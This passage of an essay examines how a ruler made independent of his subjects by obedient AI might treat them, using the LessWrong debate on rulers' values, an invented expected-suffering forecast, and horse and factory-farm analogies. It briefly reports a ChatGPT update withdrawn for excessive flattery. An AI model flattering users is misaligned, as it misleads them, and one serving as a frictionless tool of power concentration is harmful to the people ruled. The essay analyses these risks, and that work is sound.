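The sociologist Max Weber thought that the beliefs of a ruler's staff mattered more than those of his subjects. He wrote in *Economy and Society* (1922) that a ruler and his guards may share such strong interests against defenceless subjects that they can stop even pretending to them that his rule is legitimate. The ruler still has to give his guards some reason to obey, as Hume said of the praetorians, unless the guards are machines. If AI systems refused illegitimate orders, as Anthropic intends its models to do, he would have to satisfy them too, but only until he found others that obeyed.

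That leaves the ruler's own belief that he is entitled to rule. The political scientist Rodney Barker argues in *Legitimating Identities* (2001) that rulers devote much of their effort to justifying their rule to themselves and their inner circle. Ceremonies that few subjects see are one sign of this. Such a ruler would still want to feel entitled to rule after replacing all his officials with AI.

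Conscience may have restrained Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck. In 1998 he gave the national assembly the power to remove him, and in 2006 he abdicated to prepare for the country's first parliamentary elections, although many Bhutanese told him they preferred to be ruled by a king. He faced no revolt, but he may also have been protecting the monarchy. India had absorbed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, and Nepal's king was losing his throne.

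A ruler's idea of legitimate rule also includes a view of who counts as a subject. Around 1990 the same king's government drove out or frightened away some 100,000 people of Nepali origin, about a sixth of the population. It had decided that many of them were not citizens. His idea of legitimate rule did not rule out the expulsion and if anything helped to justify it, because he saw himself as the protector of a Buddhist culture that they did not share.

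### When generosity becomes cheap

Optimists reply that a ruler with advanced AI would not need much conscience, because AI would make keeping people alive so cheap that mild goodwill would be enough. The claim is easy to put into numbers. If *z* is the poverty line per person and *y* is output per person, the share of output needed to give everyone an income at the poverty line, supposing that nobody earns anything, is

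*s = z / y*

The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, and its line for upper-middle-income countries is $8.30. The table uses rounded figures for about 2024. The American line is the official US poverty line for a family of four, divided by four.

| Population and poverty line | Line per person per year | Output per person | Share needed now | Share after a tenfold rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
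| World, $3 a day | $1,095 | $21,000 | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| World, $8.30 a day | $3,030 | $21,000 | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| United States, official line | $7,800 | $86,000 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, $3 a day | $1,095 | $1,500 | 73% | 7.3% |

A ruler of the whole world could therefore keep everybody out of extreme poverty with half a per cent of what his machines produced. If he gave 0.23 per cent, the average for donor countries in Kaufmann and Pape's figures, that would not be enough until output had risen about 23-fold. Giving about 0.81 per cent, as Norway did, would be more than enough.

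The calculation depends on food, housing and energy not becoming more expensive relative to other goods. They might, because data centres and robot factories would compete with farms and homes for land and electricity. If their relative price rose fivefold while output rose tenfold, the share would fall by only half.

It also matters what the ruler wants. Suppose each doubling of his own spending gives him the same extra satisfaction. Giving away a share *s* then costs him satisfaction of

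*−ln(1 − s)*

For small shares this is roughly *s*, so a tenfold rise in output reduces the goodwill he needs to about a tenth. But that holds only for a ruler who values each extra dollar less as he gets richer. One who wants as many chips, warships or colonies on other planets as possible may value his last dollar as much as his first. If so, supporting each person remains as great a sacrifice for him however rich he gets.

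So far, the low cost of ending extreme poverty has not been enough to get it done. The World Bank counts about 800 million people living on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them the full $3, as if they had no income, would take about half a per cent of the world's output, the same share that the imagined ruler would need to support everyone. However, each government today can leave the cost to others, while a single ruler could not. Governments also spend far more on their own citizens than on foreigners, but those citizens can usually vote or make trouble.

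The horses in Leontief's comparison show what mild goodwill can look like. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them. The number of horses has since more than doubled, because people enjoy riding and can afford to keep them. Owners often treat them far better than farmers treated their working horses. But people kept only as many horses as they wanted, and most of the others went to slaughter or were never bred.

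### Would a secure ruler become kinder?

Users of the online forum LessWrong disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about the ruler's character. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026) that even Putin would probably create a good future if he no longer had to fight for power. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what someone would want after learning everything relevant and thinking for as long as they liked.

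He mainly argues that dictators do many of their worst deeds to stay in office. They buy off cronies, crush rivals and rig elections, and most of them probably do not enjoy it. He also thinks people exaggerate how evil foreign leaders are, and that reaching the top selects for competence more than for cruelty. Dictators have friends and children they love, and he argues that most people would want a world full of flourishing human beings.

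History can't show directly how a completely safe ruler would behave, because no ruler has ever been completely safe. The criminologist Manuel Eisner counted 1,513 European monarchs between AD 600 and 1800 and found that about 15 per cent were murdered. Experiments by Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010) give some support to the idea that leaders behave better when they are secure. Among students made leaders of small groups, those who most wanted to dominate withheld information from the group and shut out its ablest members when their position was insecure, but mostly served the group when it was secure.

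But the students were protecting their positions, and security removes only that motive. The replies to Habryka concern what might remain:

- Enjoyment of domination. Some people like to frighten others for its own sake, and a safe ruler could go on doing so.
- Callousness. A selfish ruler might keep a small circle of people around him and have no interest in whether anyone else lived. Habryka answers that most people want children and grandchildren, whose descendants would eventually fill the world. Those descendants would replace the existing population, though, and would not save it.
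- Status. A man whom nobody can overthrow may still lie awake over an insult. In experiments by Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2012), people with power but little respect gave others more demeaning tasks.
- Flattery. Dictators hear lies because their subordinates are afraid, and an honest AI could correct this. But the ruler would choose the AI. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering, and some users had liked it that way.

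*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (May 2026), a reply, guesses that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would go on hurting others even if they felt perfectly secure. One commenter thought that around 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy, rising to about 10 per cent among those likely to gain such power. The same commenter had looked at hereditary rulers who lived without much pressure and thought that about half had ruled well, while nobles had gained control of the rest and turned them against commoners' interests. Another commenter suspected that loyal subjects just like to say "the king was deceived by his advisers". These are all guesses, and they differ partly because the writers count different things. For example, only some of their definitions would make a monster of a ruler who tortures one old enemy but looks after everyone else.

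Habryka's standard is low. He compares a future under Putin with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, and accepts that a ruler might torture thousands of personal enemies forever and still do more good than harm. He is also describing the values a ruler would reach after long reflection. Subjects would have to live through the years before that, and a ruler who neglected them for a decade could not later compensate those who had died.

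The order in which a ruler gains knowledge and the ability to alter his own mind could also matter. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* describes a hypothetical Hitler with unlimited powers. He might discover that his reasons for hating Jews were false if he mastered economics, sociology and psychology first. But if he first learned how to alter his own mind, he might make the hatred permanent. Some commenters thought that hardly anyone would give up the freedom to change their mind, but one pointed out that religious people might do so to avoid losing their faith.

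Even a kind ruler may have an unkind heir. If each ruler has an independent chance *p* of being cruel, the chance of at least one cruel ruler among *n* is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each ruler has a 10 per cent chance (*p*) of being bad, a line of ten rulers has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one bad ruler. Under older dictatorships a country could recover from a bad reign, but a ruler who needed nobody might kill most of his subjects before his heir took over. A kind ruler could try to prevent this by giving the AI permanent rules for the treatment of subjects, but the rules would also preserve his mistakes, including any mistaken views about who counted as a subject. If AI helped a ruler live for centuries, there would be fewer successions, but his subjects would have no hope of outliving him.

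### Restraints that rest on dependence

Much of what looks like morality in these cases depended on people the rulers needed. The British government acted on the conscience of people who could vote or riot, and Qing relief kept taxpayers on the land. Legitimacy in the eyes of subjects and officials is also a form of dependence, because the ruler wants their approval so that they will obey him. But a ruler's own conscience, his private belief in his right to rule and his sense of duty could restrain him even after he had stopped needing anyone, as the people who shared money in complete secrecy suggest.

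But a ruler has to acquire these feelings somewhere. Rulers so far have grown up among parents, teachers, priests and fellow officers who could punish or shame them and taught them what a decent ruler does. The first ruler with obedient machines would already have had that education. His grandchildren might grow up among machines that never refused them anything, and nobody would be able to insist that they learn to care about their subjects.

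## Combining the evidence: would neglect or cruelty cause more suffering?

A ruler who had never learned to care about his subjects might still feed them because it was cheap, or because his father had. He might also forget about them, or enjoy hurting them. The evidence so far excludes none of these possibilities, so a forecast has to estimate how likely each one is and how much suffering it would cause. Five outcomes cover most of what could happen to a large group of subjects:

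- Provision: people get enough food, medicine and schooling to live decently.
- Neglect: the state could help them at bearable cost but doesn't.
- Exploitation: the state forces them to work, or uses them in some other way against their will.
- Expulsion or killing: the state drives them out or kills them within a short time.
- Prolonged torment: the state keeps them alive in extreme pain or terror for years.

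The last three all count here as active cruelty.

### Why the likeliest outcome may matter less

To compare the outcomes, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each by the suffering it would contain and adds up the results:

*E(S) = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ*

The sum is the expected suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of expected value among the standard meanings of "risk". An outcome with a 1 per cent chance counts as much as one with a 50 per cent chance if it contains fifty times as much suffering. People easily forget this. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* describes a tendency to think only about the hypothesis that seems most plausible and to give the others too little weight.

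How much the worst outcomes matter depends on how much worse they are than the rest. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Tobias Baumann, who writes about reducing future suffering, suggests treating it as the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful groups cooperate and what they value. Products like this tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few outcomes can be far worse than all the others. If *σ* measures how widely the logarithm of suffering varies, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes contain about 9 per cent of expected suffering when *σ* is 1, 37 per cent when it is 2 and 75 per cent when it is 3.

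Nobody knows what *σ* would be for how independent rulers treat their subjects. Baumann notes that a few wars cause a large share of war deaths, but he concludes that experience in general only moderately supports concentrating on the worst cases. But the restraints on a ruler are linked. AI that replaced the police would remove both the officers who might refuse to shoot protesters and those who might enforce the result of an election the ruler lost. If several restraints fail together, *σ* is larger than if each failed separately, and the worst outcomes matter more.

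Those outcomes could still vary widely. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that 135 words make up half of a large sample of American English. They are only 0.27 per cent of the different words in the sample, but that is still many words. Similarly, a forecaster who has imagined one kind of tyrant in detail may have missed dozens of others.

### Suffering as a by-product and suffering that someone wants

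*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classifies possible causes of suffering on an astronomical scale, but its main distinction is also useful for a single country. Baumann calls suffering incidental when it is a by-product of something else. Whoever causes it is indifferent to it, or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the sacrifices that would require. He calls it agential when somebody wants it, whether from sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge.

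Active cruelty can cause incidental or agential suffering. In the Congo, most of the suffering was incidental, because Leopold's agents wanted rubber. Suffering from neglect is nearly always incidental too. But a ruler who left a hated minority without hospitals because he wanted its members to suffer would cause agential suffering by neglect.

When suffering is a side effect of producing something, a cheaper way to produce it can end the suffering, but it won't stop someone who wants others to suffer. Cheaper machines also might not end every kind of exploitation. Baumann says future agents could cause suffering through experiments or violent entertainment, and gives gladiators as a precedent. He is thinking mainly of artificial minds, but a ruler who doesn't need workers could still use people for medical tests or sport.

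### A worked forecast

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country has 100 million people, and let one point stand for one person living for a year with chronic hunger and untreated illness. Severity is measured as a multiple of that condition. The total suffering in each outcome is the number of people affected, multiplied by the severity and the number of years.

| Outcome | People affected | Severity | Years | Points if it happens |
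|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neglect | 60 million | 1 | 30 | 1,800 million |
| Exploitation | 10 million | 3 | 20 | 600 million |
| Expulsion or killing | 10 million | 10 | 1 | 100 million |
| Prolonged torment | 1 million | 100 | 30 | 3,000 million |

To find out whether independence makes things worse, the forecaster next has to give each outcome two probabilities, one for a ruler who still needs his subjects and one for a ruler who doesn't. The probabilities below follow the general direction of the evidence. Independence makes forced labour less likely, but it makes neglect more likely and hatred easier for a ruler to act on.

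| Outcome | Chance if the ruler needs people | Expected points | Chance if he does not | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | 60% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Neglect | 15% | 270 million | 30% | 540 million |
| Exploitation | 20% | 120 million | 10% | 60 million |
| Expulsion or killing | 4% | 4 million | 8% | 8 million |
| Prolonged torment | 1% | 30 million | 2% | 60 million |
| Total | 100% | 424 million | 100% | 668 million |

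Both rulers would most likely provide for their subjects, which adds nothing to the expected suffering. The independent ruler has only a 2 per cent chance of tormenting them, but torment adds as much to the expected suffering as exploitation, which is five times as likely.

On these numbers, independence raises expected suffering by more than half, and the whole increase comes from neglect. Active cruelty falls from 154 million points to 128 million, because the reduction in forced labour outweighs the extra killing and torment. Under the independent ruler, neglect causes about four times as much suffering as active cruelty. The imbalance is even greater under Baumann's distinction, because neglect and exploitation, both mostly incidental, account for 90 per cent of the total.

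The second forecast assumes that the ruler is already completely independent. To estimate the overall danger, a forecaster would also have to multiply by the chance of getting such a ruler, using something like Forethought's estimate for extreme power concentration. That would change the size of the danger but not whether neglect or cruelty ranks higher.

### What would reverse the ranking

The inputs are guesses, so it is more useful to know how wrong they would have to be to change the conclusion. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption about the independent ruler at a time. When the chance of neglect or torment changes, the chance of provision adjusts to keep the total at 100%.

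| Assumption | Value in the example | Active cruelty causes more suffering if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of neglect | 30% | below 7% |
| People neglected | 60 million | below 14 million |
| Years of neglect | 30 | below 7 |
| Chance of torment | 2% | above 16% |
| People tormented | 1 million | above 7.9 million |
| Severity of torment | 100 | above 790 |
| People exploited | 10 million | above 79 million |

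Most of these changes are large. The rough estimate given earlier was that people with worrying dark traits might make up 8.5 per cent of rulers. Even if each of them tormented a million people, cruelty would still cause less suffering than neglect. But smaller errors can combine. If torment affected three times as many people and was also three times as severe, cruelty would cause more suffering than neglect, although neither change would be enough alone.

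Severity is the hardest assumption to check, because no experiment can establish how many years of hunger are as bad as one year of torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes a view in which the badness of suffering rises faster than its intensity. If it rises fast enough, no amount of milder suffering that could physically exist would be as bad as a single case of the most extreme kind. Someone who held that view would rank cruelty first whatever the other numbers were. Even in a less extreme version, with a severity of 1,000, the 2 per cent chance of torment would account for half of all expected suffering.

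The chance of neglect could also fall because AI made care much cheaper. If it dropped from 30 per cent to 5 per cent and the chance of provision rose to 75 per cent, active cruelty would cause more suffering than neglect, but total suffering would be two-thirds lower. Which of the two causes more suffering is therefore a separate question from how badly people would fare.

In this example, neglect ranks above killing however likely killing is, because killing scores only 100 million points even if it is certain. This is a serious objection to counting only suffering, since the main harm in killing people is that they lose the rest of their lives. Suppose each person who dies loses 40 years of life, counted as one point a year, and the ruler kills all 10 million people instead of expelling any. Killing's expected total then rises from 8 million points to 40 million. But the forecaster must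 also count the people who die of neglect. If neglect kills one in ten of those it affects, its total rises by 72 million points, so neglect still ranks higher.

### Working horses

No human ruler has ever been completely independent of his subjects, so some writers look at animals instead. Leontief's comparison between workers and horses, mentioned earlier, is useful because horses never had bargaining power. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives the number of horses and mules in the United States.

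| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

Most of the early decline in horses and mules came from breeding fewer animals. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) shows that breeders cut back quickly once tractors lowered the price of horses. By 1931 they were producing only about half the foals needed to maintain the population. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935, partly because many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode attribute that choice to the bond between people and horses.

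But fondness for horses didn't protect all of them. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that federally inspected plants slaughtered for animal food 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left American farms in 1940, and 49 per cent of those that left in 1956. Most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

Cheaper hay didn't save the horses' jobs either. Its price fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but *Learning more from horse employment history* argues that a horse still cost more to keep than its work was worth. In the comments below the essay, its author suggests that other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, fell much less. AI might make housing and medicine cheaper as well as food, which would give people better prospects than the horses had.

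Horses also offer some evidence about neglect. The last American plants that slaughtered horses for human food closed in 2007, which made cheap horses harder to sell. *Horse Welfare* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, estimates that the closures lowered the prices of low- and medium-priced horses by 8 to 21 per cent but did not affect expensive ones. Colorado's investigations of horse neglect and abuse rose from 975 in 2005 to 1,588 in 2009. One would expect this rise if owners neglect animals that have lost their value, but there was also a recession, so some owners may have cared about their horses and been unable to feed them. There were no comprehensive national figures, and some animal welfare groups doubted that the closures contributed much to the problem.

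The history of horses suggests that people can stay attached to animals for many years after they stop needing them, and that most of a population can disappear without anyone wanting to hurt it. But owners could reduce the number of horses with relatively little killing at first only because they controlled breeding. In 1920, 73 per cent of American farms had horses but only 1.5 per cent had a stallion, and owners gelded most of the males. A government that reduced its population in the same way would have to sterilise people or otherwise stop them from having children, which would itself be a grave abuse.

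### Farm animals

Chickens and pigs can't bargain either, but unlike horses they have remained useful. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that about 74 per cent of farmed land animals, or some 23 billion at any time, live on factory farms, though the figure is very uncertain.

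Hardly anyone wants these animals to suffer. Baumann uses factory farming as his main example of incidental suffering, because crowding animals together is the cheapest way to produce meat. Often the suffering comes directly from what makes the animal valuable. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment*, most of the harm to meat chickens is strongly associated with how fast they grow. Slower-growing breeds and better standards would spare each bird at least 33 hours of disabling pain (range 13 to 53 hours).

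Sentient Media reports that slower-growing breeds would add about $1 to the price of a kilogram of chicken. For a bird of 2.5 kilograms, that is at most $2.50, or less than 8 cents for each hour of disabling pain avoided. The number of hours is uncertain. When three scientists repeated four of the institute's estimates for Rethink Priorities' *Cumulative pain framework*, their results overlapped rather little, although they found that the institute consistently erred on the cautious side. Even if the true number were a third as large, people would be tolerating a great deal of pain to save a small amount of money. Optimists who expect a mildly kind ruler to provide for everyone once it becomes cheap have to explain why mildly kind shoppers don't pay slightly more to spare chickens this pain.

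Rulers might not treat subjects they don't need as badly as people treat farmed chickens. Most people think animals matter much less than humans, and shoppers rarely see how chickens live. But a ruler who lived among machines might be as remote from his subjects as shoppers are from chickens.

Farm animals are strong evidence that being useful can be worse than being useless. The egg industry has no use for male chicks, which lay no eggs and grow too slowly to sell for meat. RSPCA Australia's *What happens with male chicks in the egg industry?* notes that producers kill the vast majority on the day they hatch. Chicks of meat breeds are useful, so producers keep them alive for several weeks, often in pain. Killing a healthy chick is also a harm, but many people would rather be a chick killed at hatching than one that grows up on a factory farm.

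Usefulness also explains why there are so many farm animals, since farmers breed them by the billion to meet demand. If AI ended a ruler's demand for human labour, it would remove this cause of suffering. In the worked forecast, exploitation alone could cause more suffering than neglect if a ruler found a use for nearly everybody. Giving people a new economic role after AI would therefore protect them only if they could also refuse it.

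### Errors in combining the evidence

A forecaster who gets every piece of evidence right can still underestimate a risk by counting the same safeguard twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all orders for a massacre fail because army officers refuse to carry them out, and that foreign courts prevent half of all massacres. Multiplying the two gives a 25 per cent chance that a planned massacre goes ahead. But if the courts work only by frightening officers into refusing, the refusals already include the courts' effect, and the chance is 50 per cent.

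The mistake gets worse when AI replaces the officers. The forecaster removes one brake, keeps the other and predicts a 50 per cent chance of a massacre, although nothing is left to stop it. Forecasters can find this error by asking who would have to act for each brake to work. If two brakes depend on the same people, they should count as one. In Britain's campaign against the slave trade, for example, conscience and the vote were partly the same brake.

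The opposite mistake is to count one loss more than once. Someone might list the end of wage taxes, strikes and workers' bargaining power as three separate dangers from AI, although all three follow from machines doing the work.

Deaths are easier to count than suffering, but they don't measure all of it. Our World in Data points out that an animal's life before slaughter matters too, and Faunalytics accepts that the number killed gives an incomplete picture. *Nearly 8 billion male chicks culled per year* reports an estimate of 7.83 billion for 2024. A table of deaths would count each of those chicks, usually killed within hours of hatching, the same as a meat chicken that had lived in pain for weeks. For human subjects, a forecast based on deaths would give a low score to a prison where guards torture people for decades but keep them alive. It could also give a low score to a country where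 good hospitals keep deaths down but people live in terror of the police.

Extrapolating from the historical data is risky because every ruler in it still needed somebody. Horses show how badly a trend can mislead. After the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, the number of daily coaches fell from twenty-nine to one within about three years. But trains brought so many goods and passengers to the stations that there was more work for horses than before. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Extending that trend would have given the wrong forecast for the twentieth century, when engines became good enough to replace horses in nearly every job.

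The research on oil states has the same limit, since oil rulers still needed soldiers. Scaling up the effect of oil to estimate the effect of AI would assume that nothing new happens when a ruler no longer needs soldiers either. A precise figure for a ruler more independent than any in the data suggests this error. It is better to state where the data end and give a much wider range beyond that point.

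Forecasts that draw only on notorious regimes usually make rulers who don't need their subjects look more murderous than the evidence justifies. Baumann warns that people tend to treat examples that come easily to mind as typical. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 rulers who hardly needed their subjects, 55 provided for them, 40 neglected them and 5 massacred them. If those 5 were the best known, a historian who studied only them might conclude that such rulers always massacre their subjects.

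Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot are also poor examples of independence, since all three badly needed workers and soldiers. To learn how independence affects the way rulers treat their subjects, a researcher has to choose rulers by how little they needed their subjects, before looking at how they treated them. The comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea comes closer to doing this. A list of notorious regimes also leaves out most cases of neglect, since governments rarely become notorious for failures such as letting rural clinics close.
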